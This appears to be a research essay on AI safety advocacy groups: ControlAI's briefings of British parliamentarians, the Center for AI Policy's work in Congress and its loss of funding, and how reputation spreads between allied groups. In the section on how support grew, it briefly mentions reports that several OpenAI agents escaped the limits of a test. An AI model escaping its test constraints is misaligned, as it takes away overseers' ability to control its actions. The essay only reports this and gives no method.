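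A representative can learn from three emails that some voters care and may be watching, but not whether an advocate has a record of accuracy. An AI safety group with volunteers in the right districts could therefore win votes from legislators who know nothing about its reputation, as long as someone in the legislature has already trusted it enough to introduce a bill.

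## What happened when unknown AI safety groups asked legislators for meetings?

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. The Center for AI Policy started in Washington in June 2023 with four volunteers, none with political experience. Each went on to hold more than 150 meetings, so legislators do not listen only to groups they already trust. But neither group has yet won the law it wanted, and the Center for AI Policy ran out of money in 2025.

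### From email to signature

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, first looked for members with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so the team began to email members with no known interest. Andrea (2026), reporting ControlAI's results, says the team contacted all British lawmakers.

Parliamentarians who agreed to meet got a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two of ControlAI's staff. The staff brought recent newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often asked to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 79 per cent of respondents supported creating a British AI regulator. At the end, the staff asked parliamentarians to introduce them to any colleagues who might be interested and to publicly support a short statement.

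The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that specialised AI is beneficial but that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It asks Britain to deliver the binding regulation it promised for the most powerful systems.

Asking for a signature helped ControlAI distinguish agreement from politeness. García Martínez found that parliamentarians and their staff almost never say that a briefing was a waste of time, so the team looked for signs of real interest afterwards, such as signing the statement or offering to sponsor an event. Some supporters then argued the case in public. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article by one of them, cited the statement and its more than 100 signatories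 in calling for a law.

ControlAI has not said how many of its emails went unanswered, but a rough estimate is possible. lgonza and the co-author calculate that ControlAI's 125 signatories in May 2026 were 8.9 per cent of all British parliamentarians, including those in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which implies a total of about 1,400. If ControlAI wrote to all of them and held 160 or so meetings, about one in nine agreed to meet. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, about half of the congressional offices offered a meeting, but usually with junior staff, whereas ControlAI generally met the parliamentarian. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that only 14 of ControlAI's 140 introductory briefings up to February 2026 were with staff alone.

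An unknown group can therefore get a good number of meetings through persistence. We can't tell how many of the other eight in nine would have replied to a group they had heard of.

### Borrowed authority

Once ControlAI got a meeting, it still had to make its warning about extinction believable. If an adviser simply asserts that AI could wipe out humanity, the parliamentarian will ask how, and the adviser then has to prove an outlandish claim without any support. García Martínez therefore opened with the 2023 expert statement, explained who the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, and pointed out that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also signed. Parliamentarians read through the signatories, and some were surprised to find Bill Gates among them.

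This is borrowed authority, which means using other people's credibility to support a claim that the listener would not accept on the speaker's word. It works for an unfamiliar group like ControlAI because the parliamentarian doesn't have to trust the group itself. They can check in a minute that Hinton, a Nobel laureate, signed, and then decide whether to believe him.

When a group relies on other people's authority, critics can attack its case by questioning those people's motives. Some parliamentarians told ControlAI that technology executives exaggerate how powerful AI is in order to attract investors. García Martínez answered that Hinton had left Google to speak freely, and that some company employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to issue similar warnings.

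The signatories also lend their authority only to the statement they signed. They called for making extinction risk a global priority, not for banning superintelligence, and some of them run companies that are racing to build it. A parliamentarian who accepts their warning still needs another reason to support the ban ControlAI proposes.

Parliamentarians who accept an argument can lend it their own credibility. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), several peers cited the 2023 statement. Baroness Foster said that developers grow modern AI systems instead of building them piece by piece, and Lord Goldsmith quoted the head of Anthropic as saying that people understand perhaps 3 per cent of how such systems work. García Martínez had recommended both points in 2025 as easy for parliamentarians to remember and repeat. Foster and Goldsmith could have found these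 points elsewhere, but Baroness Ritchie credited ControlAI's briefings for her understanding that no technical solution was in sight.

Lord Fairfax, who opened the debate, thanked ControlAI for help with the speech and called it "a company working in this area", though it is a non-profit. The mistake may have been a slip, but it suggests that a legislator can rely on a group's help without knowing much about the group.

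ControlAI also tried to earn some trust of its own. García Martínez advises advocates to admit when a question is outside their expertise, say how certain they are, and give every party the same message, since any inconsistency will become obvious. García Martínez thinks that sounding confident is easy and often arouses suspicion in Parliament, where so many visitors are trying to persuade.

### How support grew

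By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three had agreed to support the campaign. By 5 May 2026, lgonza and the co-author counted 125 signatories and more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords. Of the politicians who met ControlAI and were not already supporters, about 48.5 per cent later signed.

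That rate leaves out people who signed without a meeting. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different parliamentarian who had not yet signed, 48.5 per cent of them would make only about 78 signatories, so roughly 47 others must have signed some other way. Emails from constituents account for only five to ten signatories, lgonza and the co-author estimate.

García Martínez says the first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. The list then grew steadily with each round of briefings, and once it reached 40 or 50 names, each new signature took less work. Supporters introduced ControlAI to their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more constituents wrote to their MPs.

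A longer list also made signing less risky. An MP who finds the warning plausible may still be afraid of looking foolish. If the MP signs first, a journalist may ask why one backbencher is worried about human extinction, but an MP who signs fiftieth can point to 49 colleagues from several parties. The MP may also take their signatures as evidence that the claim is sound. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since very few of the 49 may have examined the argument if most signed because others had.

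The dates partly support this account. In mid-May 2025 ControlAI had about 23 supporters, or one in three of 70 parliamentarians. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) put the total above 100 by 9 December, or about 11 new names a month. But by May 2026 the list had grown by at most 25 more, or about five a month. ControlAI may already have reached the people who were easiest to persuade. It had also started to ask its supporters for more than a signature.

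Other things were changing at the same time. García Martínez mentions that AI was becoming more visible in daily life, and that the spread of sexualised deepfakes led some parliamentarians to doubt that existing law was adequate. Events have continued to help the campaign. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, cites reports that several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test in July. Nobody has compared the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed with similar ones it didn't brief, so we don't know how many would have become concerned without a briefing.

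### Saying "extinction"

When ControlAI showed a draft of its statement to some MPs and staffers, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez sometimes believed them, but more than 100 parliamentarians then signed the statement.

The wording probably helped. The first line reports what eminent people have said, so signatories can endorse it without saying that they themselves expect AI to cause extinction. The boldest claim they make in their own voice is that superintelligence would compromise security. The campaign therefore refuted the prediction, but it relied on the authority of eminent people to do so.

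Some parliamentarians went much further in debate. Lord Fairfax told the Lords that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity. But in the same debate Baroness Bennett began from "some scepticism" and spoke of hype around human-level AI, then used her time to discuss power cuts and flood warnings.

Advocates in Washington have given more discouraging accounts. In the 2023 dialogue *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a participant who had moved to the capital had heard second-hand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they raised existential risk. Other staffers had warned that the subject would be poorly received, but gave no examples. The participant was not much swayed, having already assumed that most people would find the idea weird, and cared about whether speaking openly would lead to better decisions later, even if it meant losing some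 respect at the time.

The other participant thought that caution had done more harm. For about five years, people working on AI policy had discouraged public talk of existential risk in case it made the field look ridiculous. The participant believed policy began to change only when people ignored that advice and published open letters, including the 2023 statement, but also offered a rival explanation, that officials would have laughed at such warnings until ChatGPT made them plausible.

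The Center for AI Policy spoke openly about catastrophic risk in Congress and received respectful interest when it proposed mandatory safety audits. Its director said that when it raised a ban or pause on superintelligence research, staffers tended to stare blankly and soon end the meeting. This suggests that the proposed restrictions put staffers off more than the talk of catastrophic risk did.

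ControlAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, in which it called for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence. According to lgonza and the co-author, slightly more than one full-time employee reached 18 members and the staff of over 90 offices in about nine months. So a group that openly wants a ban can get meetings with legislators. These figures don't show how many meetings ended in blank stares, and AI had also advanced a great deal since the Center for AI Policy's early meetings.

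On this evidence, an AI safety group has little reason to hide its concern about extinction from legislators who agree to meet it. The only support for staying silent is one second-hand story and some staffers' opinions, compared with a long list of named supporters for speaking frankly. But ControlAI's success rate leaves out anyone who avoided a meeting because of the subject, so frankness may still have drawbacks that the rate doesn't reflect.

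### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI's supporters have put superintelligence on Parliament's agenda several times in 2026. In a debate on 8 January, the minister, Lord Leong, did not promise a bill and said it would be very difficult to cover everything in a single AI law. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt opened a second debate, on an international moratorium. ControlAI had once needed experts' names to be taken seriously, but Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records Hunt listing it alongside AI experts, industry leaders and citizens in an emerging coalition.

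By July, ControlAI also had a well-connected public advocate. Fortune (2026) described Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the Lords, as leading the campaign through the group.

On 8 September, Alex Sobel, who had tabled the shutdown amendment in March, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). On 11 September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

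The letter is better evidence of conviction than the original statement because it calls for a ban, which the government opposes. In May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed the milder statement, and 70 signed the letter. If members had signed the statement only to be polite to a visitor, we would expect far fewer than 70 to sign the letter, though the two lists may not contain the same people.

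The government said the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, the first full debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time. MLex says members often use such bills to raise awareness.

On 19 November, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to lead the first debate in the main Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. He planned to ask the government to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation on regulation, much as the September letter had, though *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) does not mention ControlAI.

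ControlAI has had much less contact with the people who could turn these proposals into law. Industry had at least 530 meetings with ministers, while lgonza and a co-author found about one for ControlAI, which also briefed the prime minister's office. ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, who can do little more than draw attention to a bill that the government opposes.

### How fast was it?

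lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and cheapest. Some of ControlAI's staff founded the community to which both authors belong, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclosed this and published enough figures for others to check their conclusion.

Their headline number counts MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures together. The order changes if we count only MPs, whose support is most useful for passing a law:

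| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Time | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on AI risk | about 46 | 16 months | about 35 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 192 | 5.5 years | 35 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | Motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

ControlAI gained MPs at the same rate as Zero Hour and far more slowly than the other two. Its rate would be lower still if measured from September 2024, when García Martínez held the first briefings, instead of from December.

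But the other campaigns had advantages. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already declared a climate emergency. A poll before the People's Pledge started found 61 per cent support for a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. Friends of the Earth ran the Big Ask with well over 100 staff, and about 200,000 members of the public wrote to MPs. ControlAI had about three people working on Parliament and a subject that few parliamentarians had thought about. Its campaign was not unusually fast, but keeping pace with Zero Hour from that position is impressive.

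The evaluation also rates ControlAI's request as demanding, which is debatable. Labour had promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep that promise. Signing takes a few seconds and does not commit an MP to a vote. The Big Ask also began with an easy request, but the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in 2008. After slightly longer, ControlAI had a bill that the government rejected.

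Comparing ControlAI with well-known campaigns doesn't exaggerate its success, but there is no comparison with other unknown groups that emailed Parliament and failed to get meetings. Such groups rarely write up their results, so ControlAI's experience may be much better than a new group should expect.

### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted Congress to require developers of the most advanced AI systems to undergo independent safety audits, and to let a government office block any system that failed. It held 406 meetings with congressional staff in about two years and never had more than ten full-time employees.

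The number of offices was smaller than the number of meetings, because CAIP tried to see the main AI staffers about once a quarter. Its director conceded that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a junior aide, because refusing would cause more trouble. The director's better evidence that offices welcomed CAIP was its regular repeat meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, who sometimes asked for its advice.

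Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. By the director's account, CAIP's suggestions included stronger powers for a safety office and financial independence for its officials. Accepted edits are harder to get than a meeting, because a member has to defend the text. The director withheld the offices' names, citing Washington's norms of confidentiality, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered. None of the three bills passed, but Congress passed very little that session.

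Besides being persistent, CAIP hired three lobbyists who each had at least a decade of experience in and around Congress, including former aides to a Republican and a Democratic member. Their personal standing may have secured meetings that the original volunteers would not have got.

Staffers also asked which part of the public CAIP represented and what other groups thought of its proposals. They wanted to know whether a proposal had enough support to pass, as well as whether it was accurate. CAIP's director said the organisation lost credibility when it had no good answer to these questions. It responded by recruiting student groups and building relations with industry, academics and AI ethics advocates.

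### Why the money stopped

In 2024, several donors gave CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. A year later, Open Philanthropy and several other funders turned it down. By May 2025, CAIP had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month. It closed soon afterwards.

The director said no funder had offered a specific criticism. Some preferred other projects, some no longer thought politics was a good way to make AI safer, and some had heard from third parties that CAIP was a poor use of money. The director blamed a wider habit of paying for research while neglecting the people who take its results to Congress. He or she estimated that the field employed three researchers for every advocate.

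A former employee at first held a similar view but changed it after talking to people who knew the funders. These people said CAIP had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Two founding members had also left early over disagreements about strategy. The former employee came to think these mistakes mattered more than they had first seemed to, but still believed funders demanded too much of advocacy groups. Funders worry that a clumsy advocate could make AI safety a partisan issue or help pass a bad law that lasts for decades, whereas a poor research paper usually just wastes money.

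One potential donor argued that big funders often know things they won't say publicly, so a group that all of them have rejected is probably a bad bet. That inference is weaker if the funders share a prejudice or have all listened to the same few critics. The funders had not ruled out all advocacy, since Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had previously supported CAIP itself. This makes it more likely that they were judging CAIP in particular, though it doesn't show that they judged it correctly.

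CAIP's reputation seemed to be improving in Congress while it was collapsing among funders. Several offices had invited CAIP to propose AI safety measures for the annual defence and spending bills, and it had submitted fifteen. The evidence for this comes from CAIP, which was appealing for donations at the time, and no staffer has confirmed it publicly. But the two audiences could easily have judged CAIP differently. Funders heard about departing founders and compared CAIP with other groups seeking the same money, while staffers met people who came every few months with draft clauses they could use.

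CAIP needed both audiences, and losing one led it to lose the other. Its director had warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make it harder for later advocates to be heard.

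## How do outsiders judge an organisation by the people and groups tied to it?

When the Center for AI Policy was running out of money, one potential donor judged it partly by the funders who had turned it down. Legislators' staff also judge groups by who funds or endorses them, because they can find this out much faster than they can check a group's claims. People in AI safety do the same. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair, who had been choosing people for a new team, says it is much easier to consider someone familiar than to vet a stranger from the internet.

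Judging an organisation by the people and groups tied to it can be sensible, depending on how much they really have in common, but outsiders usually have to guess how much that is.

### From a tie to a judgement

Suppose an MP's office knows that two invented groups, Tidewell and Northgate, have ties to each other, but can't tell whether Tidewell is reliable. When the office learns something about Northgate, it also revises its opinion of Tidewell. The more alike it thinks the two groups are, the more it revises that opinion.

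Say the office gives each group a 60 per cent chance of being reliable. With probability *s*, Tidewell is of the same type as Northgate, so that either both are reliable or neither is. Otherwise the two are independent, and the office can learn nothing about one from the other. If Northgate then proves unreliable, Tidewell can be reliable only if it is independent, so its chance falls to

(1 − *s*) × 60%.

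That is 54 per cent if *s* is 0.1 and 30 per cent if *s* is 0.5. If the office meets only groups that it rates above 50 per cent, Tidewell loses its meeting once *s* exceeds one sixth. Tidewell would therefore lose the meeting even if the office saw only a one-in-five chance that the two groups are alike.

Tidewell can lose the meeting even if nothing is proved against Northgate. Suppose *s* is 0.5 and a newspaper story raises the office's estimate of the chance that Northgate is unreliable from 40 to 70 per cent. Its estimate of the chance that Tidewell is reliable then drops to 45 per cent, which is still too low for Tidewell to get the meeting.

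Good news spreads in the same way. If Northgate proves reliable and *s* is 0.5, Tidewell rises from 60 to 80 per cent. Before anyone knows how Northgate will turn out, the possible gain and loss balance exactly, since a 60 per cent chance of rising to 80 and a 40 per cent chance of falling to 30 average out at 60. But an office either grants a meeting or doesn't, so the effect of the tie depends on how much trust the office requires. If it requires 50 per cent, Tidewell already has its meeting and the tie can only lose it. If it requires 70 per cent, Tidewell has no meeting and the tie might get it one. A group that offices already trust therefore has more to fear from its ties, while an unknown group has good reason to seek respected allies. ControlAI did this when it opened its briefings with the names of eminent scientists.

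The tie to Northgate matters less when the office has evidence about Tidewell itself. Suppose a reliable group's briefings are accurate 90 per cent of the time and an unreliable group's 45 per cent. Each accurate briefing then doubles the odds that Tidewell is reliable. The table shows the office's estimate before and after Northgate's failure.

| Accurate briefings from Tidewell | Before Northgate's failure | After, if *s* = 0.1 | After, if *s* = 0.5 |
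|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 75% | 70% | 46% |
| 2 | 86% | 82% | 63% |
| 3 | 92% | 90% | 77% |

Once Tidewell has given two accurate briefings, it keeps its meeting even if the office had thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it was the same type as Northgate. The office also learns that the groups had less in common than it supposed, as its estimate of *s* falls from 50 to 16 per cent after three accurate briefings and Northgate's failure.

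Forecasts about superintelligence add nothing to this record, because staff can't check them. A group that offers only forecasts stays on the top row of the table, where its ties matter most. It can protect itself by also briefing offices on things they can verify, such as what a bill says or what a company has published.

### What different ties reveal

An office that asks whether a group is reliable may want to know whether it is independent, whether it is competent and what it is trying to achieve. Most ties are evidence about only one or two of these. If Tidewell's donor commits fraud in an unrelated business, the office's staff have some reason to ask what the donor wanted from Tidewell, but almost no reason to doubt Tidewell's summary of how airlines report accidents.

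Outsiders can usually learn more about an organisation from its funders than from its other ties. Funders choose groups whose aims they like, so a grant is evidence of a group's motives. They can also refuse to renew the grant, which threatens the group's independence even if they never give orders. If one donor provides 90 per cent of a group's budget through yearly grants, the staff can work out which positions might put their jobs at risk. A donor who provides 5 per cent has little such power, and even a large donor has not steered a group towards a position it held before the money arrived.

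Sharing a funder is weaker evidence than depending on one, especially if the funder supports much of a field. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, and its recipients include universities and individual researchers as well as non-profits. AI safety is also less united than its funding might lead outsiders to think. Gage's field guide to the factions in AI politics describes a split between people around Yudkowsky's institute, who want to shut down AI development, and those around Coefficient Giving and Anthropic.

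Outsiders can draw opposite conclusions from the careers of an organisation's founders and staff. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from leading AI companies. An outsider might conclude that they know how these systems work, or that they will be lenient with their former colleagues. METR has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, from another donor-advising group and from 80,000 Hours. It began as a project of the Alignment Research Center. The Center's founder had worked at OpenAI, later took a senior post at the US government's AI standards centre and is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving.

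Transformer's sources said people generally handled such conflicts in good faith, but the article notes that these situations at least create the appearance of a conflict of interest. The criticism is more believable because Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, and a publication has little to gain by embarrassing the network that pays for it.

Attending the same event is much weaker evidence that two organisations are alike than sharing a main donor. Suppose an office starts with a 5 per cent estimate that Tidewell and Northgate are of the same type, then learns that both get most of their money from the same donor. If half of all matching pairs share a main donor, but only one in twenty other pairs do, the estimate rises to 34 per cent. Suppose the office learns instead that both directors spoke at the same conference. If that is true of 90 per cent of matching pairs and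 60 per cent of other pairs in the field, the estimate rises only to 7 per cent. When Northgate fails, the office's confidence in Tidewell falls to 39 per cent in the first case and 56 per cent in the second, so Tidewell loses the meeting only in the first.

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate a general test. A tie is informative if groups with little in common would seldom have it. Attending the same conferences is weak evidence, because rivals, critics and journalists all go to them. Sharing an office or a home for years is stronger evidence, and Transformer describes a field in which funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings. Even then, the most likely thing they share is a set of assumptions. An outsider could reasonably give less weight to agreement among ten such people without suspecting any of them of dishonesty.

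Party ties can help a group win one audience but lose another. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2021), in *Polarizing Pluralism*, argue that as control of Congress has become more closely contested, legislators have come to care more about whether a group is loyal to their party. A group can prove its loyalty by publicly supporting the party on matters outside its own field. In their example, a gun owners' organisation comes out against legal abortion. It may lose members who disagree, and that risk makes its loyalty credible to conservative legislators. Legislators in the other party conclude from the same announcement that the group is against them.

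Crosson and colleagues examined the positions that groups took on federal bills between 1990 and 2018. Over time, large majorities of groups in many industries took positions on a wider range of issues and moved further towards one side or the other. This fits the theory, but the researchers used time as a proxy for growing party competition, so something else that changed over those decades may be responsible.

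Outsiders can place a group by its vocabulary before they look up its donors. According to Gage, "safety" means preventing extinction to one faction, preventing bias to another and protecting children to Donald Trump's populist supporters, while the technology industry's allies on the right hear an attempt to capture regulation. "Accountability" can mean testing models or breaking up companies. A staffer who hears "existential risk" may label the speaker, and everyone else who uses the phrase, a "doomer", a mostly hostile term for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Vocabulary is poor evidence of motive, because a group with something to hide can easily avoid telling words, and people who share a fear of extinction may want entirely different laws.

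### Why blame spreads

Management scholars have studied similar judgements about companies. *Misery loves company* (Yu, Sengul and Lester, 2008), a theoretical article, argues that the damage from one organisation's crisis can spread through an industry. How far it spreads depends on the form of the organisation hit, the other organisations and the industry itself. By this reasoning, a scandal at one AI lobbying group should threaten other lobbying groups more than it threatens a university laboratory that studies the same risks. Yu and colleagues also speculate that repeated crises could make an industry sturdier, because they destroy some kinds of organisation faster than others.

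In *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, Yue and Ingram give three reasons why outsiders judge members of an industry together. Companies in the same industry use similar resources, technology and methods, so what one does may well be typical. Outsiders often lack the knowledge to tell companies apart, or would find it too expensive to learn. And people remember extreme events more easily than ordinary ones, so a single disaster has too much influence on how they see the whole industry.

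The first two reasons are compatible with careful reasoning. In the Tidewell example, similarity raises *s*, and ignorance leaves the office with no record to set against it. The third is a bias. If one group among fifty makes a notorious blunder, a staffer who can name only that group may treat it as representative, although the other 49 have behaved well. Emotion may distort the judgement further, since an outraged observer is unlikely to stop and estimate *s*. *Managing an Industrial Stigma Spillover* (Zhang, 2021) notes that most research explains the spread of stigma by the similarity between innocent and guilty firms, and examines moral emotions instead.

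New groups may be especially vulnerable to the bad reputations of others in their field. Yue and Ingram cite work by the economist Jean Tirole suggesting that newcomers can carry their predecessors' stigma long after those predecessors have gone. Good conduct does not fully protect an organisation either. Nike, Gap and Starbucks all suffered from campaigns against their industries despite offering better working conditions than their competitors, and activists may even prefer to target such companies because they are more likely to give in.

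A rival's disgrace sometimes helps other organisations by making them look better in comparison. In a study of American brewing that Yue and Ingram describe, breweries multiplied in states next to one that had banned alcohol. But when too many neighbouring states had bans, breweries declined because the trade itself had started to look illegitimate. An AI safety group might likewise benefit when one clumsy competitor fails, but suffer if people come to see the whole field as clumsy.

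Yue and Ingram call a shared reputation an intangible commons. Like a common pasture, it benefits everyone who uses it, but no single user has enough reason to look after it. Suppose ten AI safety groups share a reputation, and one of them can gain 3 units in donations and attention by exaggerating a risk. If it does, each of the ten loses 1 unit in trust. The group that exaggerates still gains 2 units overall, while the other nine lose 9 between them.

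One way for organisations to protect a shared reputation is to police one another. During financial panics, doubts about one of New York's commercial banks could undermine confidence in the rest. Through the New York Clearing House Association, the banks inspected one another and could punish or expel careless members. Yue and Ingram credit the association's success partly to those powers and partly to the bankers' close community and history of working together.

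AI safety groups may be a close community, but anyone can start a group without joining an association, so there is no association to expel it from. The groups also compete for donors, which makes them suspicious of one another. Similarly, when some clothing companies tried to form an alliance against sweatshops after a 1995 scandal in California, their competitors suspected them of seeking a commercial advantage.

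A shared reputation can also help. When critics regarded French nouvelle cuisine as abnormal, star chefs made it easier to accept by supporting it, which helped cooks who were not stars. The scientists who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk may have similarly helped AI safety groups they had never met.

Stigma by association is the sociological term for the discredit people acquire from a connection to someone others disapprove of. An office that trusts a group may still be wary of meeting or endorsing it, because doing either creates a connection. Crosson and colleagues make the related point that legislators have to consider how their party colleagues see a group, whatever they think of it themselves. A staffer who has received accurate briefings from Tidewell for years might keep taking its calls but advise the MP against speaking at its event, because a journalist would notice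 only the donor. Tidewell's record protects it with people who know that record, but a legislator who supports the group in public also has to answer to people who don't.

### What unlike allies can signal

Congressional staff ask about an organisation's allies even when nobody has done anything wrong, as they did in meetings with the Center for AI Policy. The group found it helped to answer accurately, even about organisations that disagreed with it, because this showed that it had talked to them and considered their objections. It also found that a coalition of twenty student groups was harder to dismiss than a single group, which could seem idealistic or naive.

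Endorsements are most useful when the endorsers judge a proposal independently. Suppose each ally endorses 80 per cent of sound proposals and 40 per cent of unsound ones. A policymaker's office that starts out 50 per cent confident that a proposal is sound should be 67 per cent confident after one endorsement and 89 per cent confident after three independent ones. If all three allies follow the same donor or expert, the office should stay at 67 per cent after the second and third endorsements. A long list of AI safety groups with overlapping staff and funders may therefore persuade an office less than a short list that includes a police association and a trade union.

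Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017) studies American groups that represent people on low incomes. Phinney argues that these groups make up for their lack of money by lobbying with very different partners, and finds that such alliances helped shape the federal welfare reform of the 1990s. This is encouraging for AI safety groups that have expertise but little money and few members.

*Prioritized Interests* (Lorenz, 2017) tested whether diverse support made congressional committees more likely to take up a bill, using 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. The study counted the different industries and causes represented among the groups for and against each bill. Three drug companies counted as one interest, while an insurer, a doctors' association and a patients' group counted as three. A committee took up a bill if it held a session to amend it or sent it to the full chamber.

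Committees were more likely to take up bills whose supporters were more diverse than their opponents. The chance was 9.3 per cent higher when this advantage was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below. The same difference in the supporters' advantage in numbers went with a 10.8 per cent lower chance. Campaign contributions from the interests on each side made almost no difference.

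On these estimates, one extra ally matters very little. The large increase in diversity is about eighteen more industries or causes. If a bill already has more supporters than opponents, the model implies that adding a supporting group from a new field raises the odds of committee action by about 2 per cent, while adding one from a field already represented lowers them by about 1 per cent.

In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz explains why bills with varied supporters are more likely to get committee time. Committees can consider only a few bills, so their chairs prefer those that can survive later votes, and varied support is an early sign that many legislators will find something in a bill for their districts. The published study (2019) reports that the diversity of supporters mattered more when different parties controlled Congress and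 the presidency, which is when chairs most need to know whether a bill can pass. But a bill that is easy to like will attract both varied supporters and committee time even if chairs ignore who supports it. Lorenz adjusted for the sponsor's party and committee role, the number of groups lobbying and other factors, but could not adjust for how good each bill was.

*Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?* (Cohen, Struthers and colleagues, 2024) provides similar evidence from 1,914 California bills related to the effects of climate change. Groups can write to the committee considering a bill, and its staff list the writers in their analysis. Bills with more diverse letter-writers were more likely to get through committee. This was the main obstacle, since 41 per cent of bills failed there and only 2 per cent lost a floor vote. The relationship was strongest where well-established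 organisations had lobbied little or not at all. A letter costs far less than a lobbyist, so a small AI safety group could afford to ask a diverse set of allies to write.

Diverse alliances don't always help. *When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 issues in Britain and four other European countries. Diverse coalitions got more of what they wanted than uniform ones on issues that many groups were lobbying about, but less on quieter issues. Junk had predicted this because, when many groups are lobbying, politicians worry more about a backlash if support is narrow, and coalition members have more reason to overcome their differences. On quieter issues, members of a diverse coalition still have to spend time reaching agreement, but they gain less from its breadth.

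Civil servants may respond differently from elected politicians. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied joint comments on nearly 350 rules proposed by American federal agencies. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but bipartisan coalitions had no such advantage. Coalitions also had more influence when a rule attracted less attention. Agency staff don't face re-election, which may be why they cared less about partisan breadth and publicity.

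AI policy has already brought together some allies with very different politics. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Gage credits a coalition that ran from Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders on the left to Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley on the right, and more than 290 state legislators had also objected. Policymakers could not dismiss that opposition as the project of one donor or one party. But these allies agreed on little beyond stopping the moratorium, and it is easier to oppose a measure together than to agree on the text of a new one. The victory was also incomplete, because an executive order that December created a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

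Pressure on groups to choose a party makes such alliances harder to form. In *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, an interview with Crosson, Grossmann observes that American groups increasingly build coalitions within parties, although this has not historically been the most effective way to change policy. An AI safety group that pleases one party by supporting the rest of its programme may find it harder to recruit allies from the other party, whose signatures would be the most informative.

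Even a varied coalition can mislead. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that groups sometimes join forces to hide bad news. Suppose Tidewell and a trade union each commission a study of a reporting rule that would achieve nothing, and each study has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly favouring the rule. If they lobby separately for rival versions, each has to show its own evidence. If they lobby together for one version, they can show a favourable study and withhold an unfavourable one. The chance that at least one study is favourable is 51 per cent. The office can't tell whether the partners withheld a second study or never commissioned one.

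In Dodyk's model, groups filter their evidence in this way when their aims differ moderately and the policymaker has no strong alternative to their proposal. If the alternative is strong, the groups need all the favourable evidence they can find, so they pool their research and the policymaker learns more than from either group alone. A staffer shown an impressive list of dissimilar allies could therefore ask what research they did before they agreed, and whether any of it counted against the proposal.

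## How far does one group's scandal or radicalism change the standing of others?

Tidewell's losses when Northgate failed were invented numbers. Researchers have measured real losses by tracking share prices, citations and donations after an accident, a fraud or a poor rating elsewhere in the same field. Those not involved usually lost something, but far less than those who were. They tended to lose more if they closely resembled the party at fault, and in some cases they lost nothing. These studies measured the reactions of investors, scientists and donors, and a legislator's office may react differently. Radicalism is also different from misconduct, and a radical group can help the standing of similar groups as well as harm it.

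### How much the innocent lose

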